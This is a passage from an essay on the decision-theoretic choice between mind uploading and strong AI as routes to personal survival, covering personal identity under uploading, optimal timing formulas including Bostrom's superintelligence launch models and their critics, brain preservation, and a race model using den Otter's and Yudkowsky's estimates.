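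Chalmers imagines gradually uploading Dave by replacing 1% of his brain each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, and if he survives each one, he survives them all. Someone could object that he dies a little each month, but by the same reasoning the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking a person would also survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to have one.

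A 2009 survey of 931 philosophers included a similar question, about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. About 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

List members had the same argument in December 2000. Harvey Newstrom preferred gradual uploading because there would be only one person at a time. John Clark imagined keeping the neurons he removed and assembling them into a second brain, which would also insist it was the original person. Another member, Emlyn, answered that the artificial brain would have the original stream of consciousness and the reassembled one would be a copy. Emlyn's answer is consistent, but it means a brain made entirely of someone's own neurons could be the copy.

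Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the choice of method cannot determine whether a person survives. They assume that both methods work perfectly and produce identical artificial brains. They compare each method with an imaginary operation that replaces every neuron at the same instant.

They argue that scanning and instant replacement differ mainly in distance. A scan may lead to a new brain across the room, while an artificial neuron sits perhaps 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from the one it replaces. But added up over a whole brain, those distances come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. It would be strange if a person could survive being moved one distance but not a slightly longer one.

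The difference between instant and gradual replacement is speed. Even a 100-day procedure would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second, and a one-day procedure would have to replace a million. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person should survive at one speed and die at a slightly higher one when the finished brain is identical. Since no experiment could detect such a speed limit, they think the simplest view is that there isn't one.

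Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car remains the same car if mechanics replace its parts over many years, but not if they discard every part overnight and build the same model from new ones. He explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. When replacement is slow, each new part has time to become part of the working object and help cause its later states. When everything changes at once, the old object contributes nothing to the new one's next state.

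Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97% of the parts are established at any moment. At ten parts per unit, 70% are established, and if all the parts are replaced at once, none are. The share not yet established is the time one part takes to become established divided by the time the whole replacement takes. If an artificial neuron needed a day to become established, a 100-day upload would keep 99% of the brain established, and a ten-day upload 90%. Nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would need, or what percentage would be enough.

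Weber has found a real difference between fast and slow replacement, so Wiley and Koene's comparison is incomplete. Whether the difference matters for survival is less clear. Whether a rebuilt car is the same car depends partly on how people choose to use words, and Chalmers doubts that such examples tell us much about persons. Weber claims only that it's reasonable to prefer gradual uploading, and he grants that his case relies on disputed assumptions, in particular that a person survives only if the physical system supporting their mind continues.

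A self-interested person can act on that preference without settling the dispute, because none of these philosophers thinks scanning is safer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a person would survive both methods, a 40% chance that they would survive only gradual uploading, and a 30% chance that they would survive neither. Gradual uploading then offers a 70% chance of survival and scanning 30%. Den Otter was right to prefer the gradual method. But a 30% chance matters a lot to a dying person with no other option, so his complete refusal of scanning makes sense only if he was certain that it never works or had something better available.

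Weber's view also has an awkward consequence for den Otter. If survival depends on the same physical system continuing, an upload that moves to a new computer by copying its files will die, and restoring it from a backup after a fire will not bring it back. Yudkowsky noticed part of this problem in July 1999, when he answered den Otter's rejection of scanning with "So. No backups." Without backups, uploading adds less to a long biological life, so the break-even chance in Agar's wager rises. Someone who thinks copies preserve the person would expect both a better chance of surviving and a larger gain from uploading.

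### Upgrading

A person who survives uploading might still be lost while becoming superintelligent. Yudkowsky warned that people who upgraded themselves might go insane, because he thought human minds are "NOT designed to tolerate architectural changes". He thought anything a person wanted to preserve had a better chance in a clean AI design, although he put that chance at zero too. But an AI that shared den Otter's motives would not satisfy him, because it could carry them out after he was dead.

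Yudkowsky also argued that an upgrade might leave a perfectly sane being that was no longer den Otter. He wrote that if upgrading changed people so much that they all stopped being cooperative, it would probably change the rest of their personalities too.

Den Otter replied that he was no longer who he had been at 2, 5 or 12, and in some ways was the opposite, but still considered himself the same person. Drugs and dreams can also temporarily change people a great deal. He wasn't too worried about personality changes as long as he remained "conscious and reasonably in control" while they happened.

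Other philosophers give his reply some support. Wiley and Koene point out that an old man may remember nothing of his childhood, yet nobody says that the child died. Chalmers thinks a person could reasonably expect to survive a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before.

A person who changes gradually, with continuity at every stage, can still end up with very few of their original motives. If each upgrade preserves 99% of them, 37% remain after 100 upgrades and about 0.004% after 1,000. Den Otter might be content with that, since he mainly wanted to experience the ascent. Agar suspects that most parents would be as horrified by the prospect of not caring about their children as by being unable to protect them. For someone who wants to live in order to look after particular people, losing that motive may be as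 bad as death, even if the same person survives.

Childhood is also a poor guide to the risk of insanity, because billions of children have grown up but nobody has redesigned an adult mind. Den Otter's condition that the person stay in control becomes harder to meet as upgrading speeds up, since an upload whose abilities double every ten minutes has little time to notice a mistake. Agar adds a more speculative danger, that consciousness may be impossible above a certain speed, since the brain's fastest work, such as calculating the path of a tennis ball, is unconscious.

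The danger of upgrading is a reason to prefer the AI strategy, provided that the AI is friendly. In the rivalry that den Otter expected, an upload that stopped upgrading would fall behind and might be killed. Under a friendly Sysop that kept the peace, people could upgrade slowly or stop whenever they liked, and the Sysop could watch for signs of insanity.

### When the doubts cancel out

Let *p* be the chance that strong AI spares a person and offers to preserve them, *q* the chance that the enhancement-first strategy delivers a working upload that survives its rivals, and *s* the chance that a working upload is conscious and is the same person. If the AI also preserves people by uploading them, the person's chance of surviving is *ps* if they bet on strong AI and *qs* if they choose enhancement first. Doubts about uploading lower *s*, which makes both strategies less attractive without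 changing which is better.

If the AI can keep people alive in healthy biological bodies, they don't have to take that risk, and the choice is between *p* and *qs*. In the table, *p* is 20%, *q* is 30% and *s* is 50%.

| How the AI preserves people | Survival with AI first | Survival with enhancement first |
|---|---|---|
| By uploading them | 10% | 15% |
| By extending biological life | 20% | 15% |

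With these figures, biological life extension makes AI the better choice whenever *s* is below two thirds. If *p* and *q* are equal, as den Otter's last estimates suggested, any doubt about uploading makes AI the better choice. With Yudkowsky's figures, AI was already by far the better choice.

A friendly superintelligence could probably extend biological life. If Agar is right that this is easier than uploading, an AI that could upload people could presumably do it too. The Sysop was only supposed to offer den Otter an upload, so he could have declined and stayed as he was.

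People following the enhancement-first strategy could also stop before uploading and rely on implants and human medicine. If medicine advanced quickly enough, they too would avoid the doubts about uploading. But they would remain much less capable than any strong AI somebody else built, which is the position den Otter wanted to escape.

Doubts about survival also affect the comparison if the two strategies lead to different kinds of uploading. Without neuron-sized machines, human researchers are more likely to achieve scanning than gradual replacement, but a superintelligence might be able to build those machines. With the earlier figures of 70% for surviving gradual uploading and 30% for surviving a scan, AI first gives a 14% chance of survival (20% × 70%) and enhancement first gives 9% (30% × 30%). If scanning is useless, as den Otter believes, the 9% falls to zero, and his plan depends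 entirely on humans developing gradual replacement before anyone builds strong AI.

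## When to stop waiting

A person who is sure they would survive uploading still has to choose when to do it. The procedure will probably be most dangerous when it is new, which is a reason to wait, but anyone who waits too long may die first. The first and second waves of uploads must also worry about each other, but someone with no rivals would face the same choice.

### A rule for the date

An idealised case shows how the two dangers balance. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose uploading is available today and fails with probability *r*₀. As the engineers improve, the risk falls at a steady rate *k*, so after *t* years it is *r*₀e^(−*kt*). In the meantime the person has a constant hazard rate *h* of dying from something else. The chance of living for *t* years and then uploading successfully is:

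e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*₀e^(−*kt*))

Now suppose the risk has fallen to *r* and the person considers waiting a little longer. Better technique adds to their chance of success at a rate of *kr* per year. The danger of dying first reduces it at a rate of *h*(1 − *r*), because someone who dies loses only the chance they had. Waiting is worthwhile while *kr* is larger than *h*(1 − *r*), which means while the risk is above this threshold:

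*h* / (*h* + *k*)

The person should upload when the risk falls to the threshold, or immediately if it is already lower. The table assumes that the procedure starts with a 50% risk and that *k* is 0.2, so the risk falls by about 18% a year.

| Hazard of dying per year | Upload when the risk reaches | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8% | 11.8 years | 85% |
| 0.1 (grave illness) | 33% | 2 years | 54% |

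Uploading immediately would give both people a 50% chance. The healthy person would therefore lose 35 percentage points by rushing, while the ill person would lose only four. The ill person would lose more by waiting 11.8 years like the healthy one, which would cut their chance to 29%.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula gives no value to life before uploading, so dying in the procedure after ten more good years counts as no better than dying today. If the years before uploading count too, and a successful upload is worth *L* years of ordinary life, the threshold becomes (*h* − 1/*L*) / (*h* + *k*). At a constant 1% hazard, the healthy person in the table could expect another 100 years. Their threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4% if a successful upload is worth 200 years, and to zero if it is worth only 100. People who care less about the distant future have another reason to wait, because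 the ordinary years come first.

*h* should include only the dangers that uploading removes, because those that continue afterward mostly cancel out. If a hostile AI would kill uploads and biological people alike, for example, uploading sooner doesn't help. Den Otter hoped to escape into space, so for him a nanowar might belong in *h*. Adding a 17% yearly hazard of war to the healthy person's 1% would raise the threshold to 47%.

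Waiting doesn't reduce every doubt. If someone thinks there is a 70% chance that an upload would really be them, practice on other patients won't change that. This doubt lowers the chance of success by the same proportion on every date, so it affects whether they should upload at all, but not the best date if they are determined to do it. It would be a mistake to add the doubt to the surgical risk and wait for the total to fall to 4.8%, because the doubt alone would keep it at 30% or more.

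The formula also treats every failure as death. An upload that lives on in confusion or distress might be worse off than a dead person. If failure would be as bad as success is good, the threshold halves.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the same trade-off to AI. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease who otherwise has only months to live. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

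Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. His question is therefore close to den Otter's, although he averages over everyone alive.

His first model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy person's in their early twenties, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

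The next model allows a delay. During each year of delay, safety researchers reduce the risk by a fixed proportion and 2.5% of people die. Bostrom's solution is the waiting rule with the correction for *L*, where *L* is 1,400 years. The table shows the threshold his formula gives for different rates of safety progress, and the best delay for three starting risks.

| Risk reduction per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
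|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4. A reader who reran the model reported the error in the LessWrong comments on the paper, and the formula also gives 31.4.

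It makes sense to wait only briefly when progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Longer waits make sense when progress is somewhere in between. The same is true of uploading, so a person who hears that the procedure is hardly improving has a reason to upload sooner or not at all.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

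Bostrom then adds three cumulative complications. First, he applies a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes distant years count for less. Next, he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he assumes people are cautious, so that each extra year is worth a little less to someone who already expects a long life. He takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics. The table shows the best delay when the risk starts at 50%.

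| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And caution | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The complications can change the best time to stop waiting by decades if safety improves slowly, but they hardly matter if it improves quickly. Even in the cautious version, the risk at launch is high, at about 21% if safety improves by 10% a year and 48% if it improves by 1%.

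Making life after the launch more attractive shortens the delay only up to a point. Even if that life were 10,000 times better, people would sometimes do best to wait, since a failed launch would lose them that life too. Discounting favours delay when the main gain is extra centuries of life, but it can favour an earlier launch when the main gain is a much better life, because impatient people want that life to start soon.

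### A short pause at the end

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after strong AI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. The risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If strong AI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until it arrives, the best pause before launching is 1.3 years. If people could choose when strong AI arrives, they would do best to have it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

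That figure appears repeatedly in his results, and it equals the combined length of the two fast periods. His advice to pause briefly therefore follows from his assumption that the fast progress will be brief. If researchers needed ten years with the real system to learn much about it, the best pause could be far longer.

The best pause also depends on the death rate. If strong AI were available today with a 50% risk, the best pause would again be 1.3 years. But if medicine had already lowered people's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

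Bostrom also models safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. People then do better by launching early after good results and waiting after bad ones than by fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Someone waiting to upload could follow a similar policy, based on what happens to earlier patients.

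Bostrom sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards strong AI and be ready to pause before fully deploying it. He thinks a leading developer could pause fairly safely by using up its lead, though he says current leads are only a few months. He worries more about bans, which might push the work into secret military programmes, let computing power build up until progress resumes explosively, or become permanent. He adds that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

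### Objections to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations, assumes that people care mostly about their own well-being, and never discusses consent. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", a bold claim with a modest one to retreat to. Bostrom could argue for speed and then say he was only calculating what one moral view implies.

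In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't defend that moral view as correct, but that it might be part of a better one. Habryka answered that the paper still treated it as a reasonable basis for society's decisions, and compared the view to not caring whether other people die as long as one survives. Bostrom later pointed out that he had written several papers from the opposite standpoint, in which future people matter most.

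Advice for an egoist can leave out future generations, but most people aren't pure egoists, and the results are sensitive to how altruistic they are. The reader who found the error also calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008.

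Jan Kulveit objected that in Bostrom's surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's own preferences. The objection is fair when the comparison is applied to AI, because a failed operation would kill everyone else as well. It doesn't apply to uploading, where each patient can choose the date and accept the risk for themselves, so the comparison fits uploading better than it fits AI, the case Bostrom designed it for.

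Another reader thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". But the reader was wrong to think that a million years would have made it best to launch immediately in all but extreme cases. With safety improving by 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, replacing 1,400 years with a million shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The number matters much more in the first model, where people must either launch now or never launch.

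Cousin_it raised a more serious problem for selfish readers, which is that AI could do worse than kill them. If powerful people align it to themselves, everyone else might end up in servitude they can't escape. In Bostrom's models, death is the worst outcome. Allowing for a fate worse than death lowers the acceptable risk, as it does for a botched upload.

Bostrom also doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, though he calculates what would happen if death rates fell. Someone who expects good anti-ageing treatments within 20 years has a strong reason to wait for safer AI and a safer upload.

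In the basic version of the model, the wait eventually ends because the risk keeps falling while the threshold stays the same. This answers one reader's worry that the model would lead to the same delay every year, so that nobody ever launched. Real people could still keep delaying, like Bostrom's example of a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water each time. A person waiting to upload might do well to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept.

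### Waiting in storage

Brain preservation is an attempt to keep waiting after death, though nobody has revived a preserved person. The most common method is cryonics, in which technicians replace much of the body's water with a chemical that prevents ice, then cool the body.

Ordinary cryonics usually starts too late. In *Nectome*, Max Harms explains that the brain's smallest blood vessels begin to close within minutes after blood stops flowing, and protective chemicals then can't reach much of the tissue. Harms, who works at MIRI and has long been enthusiastic about cryonics, was 90% sure that most clients wait more than a day between legal death and preservation. He gave a 15% chance that the chemicals adequately reach the most important regions of a typical client's brain.

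Even a successful procedure distorts the brain. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, the chemicals draw water out of the tissue, so the brain loses half its weight or more, and practitioners currently treat this shrinkage as a sign that the procedure has gone well. The information might survive, but tracing the connections between neurons becomes much harder.

A newer method fixes the brain before cooling it. Technicians pump in glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde that locks proteins in place, then add chemicals to prevent ice. Aurelia Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy used this method to preserve a rabbit brain and later a pig brain, winning both prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation. The foundation's judges examined the tissue under electron microscopes to see whether the connections between neurons were still traceable.

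Those brains came from ideal laboratory conditions. Song's company, Nectome, has since tried to get the same quality after a realistic death. According to Future Timeline (2026), Nectome's latest study on pigs preserved neurons, synapses and membranes in fine detail. Nectome's *Less Dead* shows a section from a rat brain that the team preserved five minutes after death and kept at 60°C for about 12 hours. Its connections are still traceable. But the company found that the procedure has to start within 12 minutes of death.

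The evidence from human brains is weaker. In *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, researchers soaked fixed human brains in protective chemicals instead of pumping the chemicals through the blood vessels. CT scans showed that the chemicals took about ten months to spread evenly. Tissue frozen too soon had what looked like damage from ice crystals. Nectome's team has practised on donated human bodies, but success with a pig doesn't guarantee success with an elderly patient whose arteries are damaged.

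### Whether structure is enough

Preservation stops all activity in the brain, so it can work only if the brain's structure holds what makes someone who they are. *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive* points to operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients recover, so memories must be able to survive without continuous activity. This is good evidence that the structure stores memories, but the patients' cells stay alive, unlike those in a fixed brain.

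It is less clear how much of the structure has to survive. Nectome's *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough* estimates that a synapse may contain two million proteins and that nearly all of them remain after fixation. The company admits that people in the field disagree about how much is necessary. It also sells the procedure, which is a reason to discount its confidence somewhat, although it has invited outside checks.

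Fixation suits scan-and-copy uploading better than gradual uploading, because fixed neurons no longer work and so can't be replaced one by one while the person is awake. Nectome lets clients say which kinds of revival they would accept. Den Otter, who thought a scan produced only a copy, would presumably have chosen repair of the original brain. That would probably require molecular nanotechnology, so his chance of revival would be much smaller than that of someone who accepts scanning.

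### Who can get it in 2026

Cryonics is already for sale but very rare. The two largest providers, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, have each preserved about 250 people in roughly 50 years, and Harms thinks almost certainly fewer than 50 people are preserved worldwide each year. Tomorrow.bio, a newer provider, also sells it.

In March, Nectome hoped to gain accreditation and start preserving people this year. It began selling places in advance, and Harms bought two at an early price of $20,000 each. Because of the 12-minute limit, the company plans to accept only terminally ill people who use legal medical aid in dying. Oregon requires these patients to have a prognosis of less than six months. The patients would also donate their brains and bodies to research, according to a news article reposted in *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026).

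These conditions make preservation a fallback for people who are already dying. It doesn't help someone who dies suddenly, and dementia may destroy much of a person's memory before they qualify. A healthy person who chose it would give up the life they have for a revival that nobody has achieved.

### How preservation changes the threshold

Let *c* be the chance that a person who dies while waiting ends up alive again through preservation. Waiting is then less dangerous, because each death loses only part of the person's prospects. In the waiting rule, the threshold becomes:

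(1 − *c*) × *h* / (*h* + *k*)

If *c* is 50%, the healthy person's threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4%, and the gravely ill person's from 33% to 17%. With *k* at 0.2, both should wait about three and a half years longer than before. If *c* is 15%, they should wait about ten months longer.

A high value of *c* is hard to justify because so many things have to go right. Harms guesses that perhaps three quarters of Americans could in theory qualify for aid in dying. Suppose a person has that 75% chance of a well-timed preservation, a 60% chance that it keeps everything important, a 70% chance that the storage lasts, and a 50% chance that somebody later revives them successfully. The overall chance of success is then about 16%. The last three figures are invented, but even these fairly generous guesses produce a modest result. The chance of revival also depends on whether strong AI spares people,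 since a hostile AI would have no reason to revive anyone.

Several readers pointed out that preservation could also change Bostrom's results. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, his basic model favours launching immediately, which gives people an average of 700 years of life. Waiting 50 years would reduce this to about 310, mainly because most people would have died. But if everyone who died had been preserved, with a 90% chance of revival after a successful launch, waiting 50 years would raise the average to about 935.

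Bostrom agreed that better cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait. He thought current preservation methods might already be good enough, but that the social obstacles were formidable and hardly anyone signed up. Signing up improves a person's own odds but gives other people no reason to delay AI.

### At thirty and at eighty

Age changes the answer more than most of these refinements. Suppose, using round numbers rather than a life table, that a healthy 30-year-old has a 0.1% yearly hazard of dying, an 80-year-old has a 6% hazard, and both double every eight years. As before, uploading is available now with a 50% risk, and *k* is 0.2. The threshold rises with the hazard, and each person should upload when the falling upload risk meets their threshold.

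| | Healthy 30-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Best wait | 16 years | 3 years |
| Risk accepted | 2% | 28% |
| Chance of success | 95% | 59% |
| Best wait if *c* is 50% | 18.6 years | 5.6 years |
| Chance of success if *c* is 50% | 97% | 72% |

Preservation adds 13 percentage points to the 80-year-old's chance and only two to the 30-year-old's. The gap is probably wider in practice, because old people more often die of diseases that give some warning. Most deaths among people in their early twenties, and probably many around 30, have external causes such as accidents, so a preservation team is unlikely to arrive within 12 minutes.

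The difference is starker because uploading isn't available yet. If it becomes available in 20 years, the 30-year-old has about a 95% chance of living that long under these assumptions, and the 80-year-old about 4%. A 16% chance from preservation would be four times the 80-year-old's chance of surviving until then. The 30-year-old can reasonably spend money on making uploading safer before paying for storage, though signing up later may be harder if they fall ill unexpectedly.

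The two would also benefit from launching AI at different times. If safety improves by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that the 80-year-old should accept a launch once the risk of dying from it falls to about 36%, whereas the 30-year-old should wait until it is below 1%, at least while their own mortality risk stays so low. Bostrom accepts that old and ill people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour them. But a launch, unlike an upload, happens on the same date for everyone. If developers launch when the risk suits the 80-year-old, the 30-year-old has to take the same 36% chance of dying.

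## Which assumptions decide the comparison

Hardly anyone can choose when developers launch a strong AI, but people can work to bring AI closer, bring uploading closer, or make AI safer. Finding out which of these most benefits a particular person requires combining the separate estimates, which den Otter and Yudkowsky never did. The model below is a reconstruction that neither of them proposed. It is much too simple to be a forecast, but it shows which of their disagreements could have changed the decision.

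### A race between three events

Suppose uploading, strong AI and a nanotechnological catastrophe arrive at constant yearly rates *u*, *a* and *n*, and whichever comes first determines whether the person survives. A catastrophe kills the person. The person survives with probability *b* if AI comes first and *s* if uploading comes first, where *s* accounts for the risks from the procedure and from other uploads, and for doubt about whether an upload is the same person.

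In any short period, the chance that one of the three events happens is proportional to *u* + *a* + *n*, and uploading's share of that chance is *u* / (*u* + *a* + *n*). The person's overall chance of survival is therefore:

*V* = (*us* + *ab*) / (*u* + *a* + *n*)

Den Otter and Yudkowsky both accepted that the first arrival would settle things, because they expected even the first uploads to start a Singularity.

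The derivative of *V* with respect to *u* measures what slightly faster uploading is worth. It equals [*s*(*u* + *a* + *n*) − (*us* + *ab*)] / (*u* + *a* + *n*)², which simplifies to the first line below. The other two lines follow in the same way.

- Hastening uploading: (*s* − *V*) / (*u* + *a* + *n*)
- Hastening AI: (*b* − *V*) / (*u* + *a* + *n*)
- Making AI safer: *a* / (*u* + *a* + *n*)

Hastening a technology helps a person if the technology offers them a better chance of survival than they have overall. Otherwise it does harm, because it leaves less time for something better to arrive. For equal changes in rate, hastening AI is better than hastening uploading if *b* is greater than *s*. The dates don't affect this comparison, because *V* and the total rate are the same in both formulas.

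### The odds of 1999

Yudkowsky's CRNS dates are 2040 for uploading, 2020 for AI and 2015 for nanotechnology. If we read these as average waits from 1999, the waits are 41, 21 and 16 years. Treating the arrival of nanotechnology as the catastrophe is pessimistic, but Yudkowsky did expect a nanowar before 2015. With these waits, uploading comes first 18% of the time, AI 35% and catastrophe 46%.

The table uses 30% for *b* and compares Yudkowsky's figure for *s* with the highest figure den Otter claimed for people directly involved in an upload. Each gain is the increase in survival, in percentage points, for each percentage point added to a yearly rate. These gains hold for small changes.

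| | *s* = 0.1% (Yudkowsky) | *s* = 50% (den Otter) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of survival | 10.6% | 19.7% |
| Gain from hastening uploading | −0.78 | +2.25 |
| Gain from hastening AI | +1.44 | +0.77 |

Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's 0.1% should hasten AI, and someone who accepts den Otter's 50% should hasten uploading. Both answers would stay the same if the dates for AI and uploading were swapped. The dispute over rivalry among uploads, which produced the 0.1%, therefore mattered more than the dispute over dates, although Yudkowsky treated the twenty-year gap between the dates as decisive.

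The dates do affect whether the less favoured technology is worth having at all. Even with *s* at 50%, den Otter would have gained from faster AI, because a catastrophe was so likely to come first. With *b* at 30%, faster uploading would have helped him only if *s* was above 13%.

Den Otter thought that everyone would have a better than 10% chance. If people outside his group had exactly 10%, their overall chance would be 12.4%, and each point added to uploading's rate would lower it by 0.18 points while raising a group member's by 2.25. By den Otter's figures, then, Yudkowsky was wrong to say that selfish and altruistic people should do the same thing.

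Yudkowsky's estimates from March 1999 offer a rough check on the model. If *b* is 50%, which matches his coin flip, and *s* is 0.1%, the overall chance of survival is 18%. This is consistent with his estimate of at most 30% for humanity.

### The odds if AI is close

Now suppose the average waits are 30 years for uploading, 5 for AI and 50 for a catastrophe. The uploading figure matches the forecast of a few decades for brain emulation, and the AI figure is at the early end of current forecasts. The catastrophe figure is a guess, and it covers any fatal catastrophe rather than only one caused by assemblers, because assemblers look distant. AI then comes first about 79% of the time, uploading 13% and catastrophe 8%.

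Each percentage point added to *b* now adds 0.79 points to a person's chance of survival, compared with 0.35 in the 1999 case. To match a one-point rise in *b* by speeding up uploading, even with *s* at 50%, people would have to cut the average wait from 30 years to about 23. In the 1999 case, cutting it from 41 years to 38.5 would have been enough. AI safety therefore deserves the effort unless raising *b* by one point is as hard as shortening brain research by seven years.

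The next table starts with *s* and *b* both at 30% and changes one figure at a time. Each row lists the man whose view of *s* and *b* is closest to the values in that row, but all rows use the new waits.

| Change | Closest view | Survival | Hastening uploading | Hastening AI | One point safer AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Den Otter, March 2000 | 27.6% | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.79 |
| *s* = 0.1% | Yudkowsky, March 2000 | 23.7% | −0.93 | +0.25 | +0.79 |
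| *s* = 50% | Den Otter, July 1999 | 30.3% | +0.78 | −0.01 | +0.79 |
| *b* = 1% | Den Otter, March 1999; Yudkowsky, 2026 | 4.7% | +1.00 | −0.15 | +0.79 |
| *b* = 70% | | 59.2% | −1.15 | +0.43 | +0.79 |
| Uploading 10 years away | | 28.1% | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.63 |
| AI 20 years away | | 24.2% | +0.56 | +0.56 | +0.48 |
| Catastrophe 10 years away | | 21.0% | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.60 |

Adding one percentage point to the annual chance of arrival cuts the average wait for uploading from 30 years to 23, but the wait for AI only from 5 years to 4.8.

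The starting row uses den Otter's position of March 2000 because he had told Yudkowsky that 10% to 70% was a reasonable range for both AI and uploads, which gives neither technology an advantage. Changing the waits does not break this tie, but changing *s* or *b* does so immediately.

Yudkowsky's current view is in the same row as den Otter's earliest one. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world prepare for superintelligence. They give no figure for *s*, so the 30% in that row is an assumption. But with *b* at 1%, uploading is the better technology to hasten for any *s* above 1%.

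Making AI safer also gives selfish people more reason to hurry. As *b* rises from 30% to 70%, the gain from hastening AI rises from 0.09 to 0.43. Similarly, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that launching AI at a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should accept a higher risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger.

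### Where constant rates mislead

Assuming constant rates overstates uploading's chance of coming first. In the case where AI is close, it gives uploading about a 3% chance of arriving within a year, which people in the field would not believe. If uploading can't arrive for 20 years and then takes another ten on average, it comes first only 0.4% of the time instead of 13%, which makes work on AI safety even more important.

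The 1999 case has the same fault. The first of the three events happens after 7.4 years on average, in 2006, which was Yudkowsky's most optimistic date for his own AI project, not his realistic one.

A better model would let each person enter a range of dates. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced *Uncertain Future*, a web application that does this. It turns a user's probability distributions into probabilities for brain emulation, strong AI and brain-inspired computing.

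With realistic dates, the comparison also depends on how close together brain emulation and AI are likely to arrive. *Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the online guide to Bostrom's book, notes that promoting emulation makes more sense if you expect the two at about the same time. If AI is expected 25 years earlier, bringing emulation forward by one year will rarely change which comes first.

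Which technology arrives first may not decide the comparison either, because uploads could still be followed by the second transition Bostrom warned about, to strong AI. According to the guide, he expected this transition to be less explosive because emulations would already be fast and numerous. He concluded that emulation probably reduces the danger of the first transition, but its overall effect is unclear.

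In this comparison, *s* has to include both the danger from other uploads and the danger from the later AI. If a person has a 60% chance of surviving the arrival of uploads, and would have a 30% chance of surviving if AI came first, uploading first is better only if the uploads raise the later AI's chance of sparing people above 50%. The case for uploading would then depend on how much uploads could improve AI.

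Den Otter had a similar worry about AI. On 15 March 2000 he told Yudkowsky that handing over control might help people through the early dangers but still prove a fatal mistake later. He thought uploading might be riskier at first, but that anyone who got through it would be safe. Estimates of *b* and *s* should therefore both cover the whole future.

A person may also want more than survival. When Yudkowsky brought up den Otter's 50% estimate for AI, den Otter replied that this was the chance of surviving at first, and put the chance of paradise at 25%. Someone who mainly wants to stay alive should use 50% for *b*, while someone who would be miserable as an unenhanced human under an AI's protection should use 25%.

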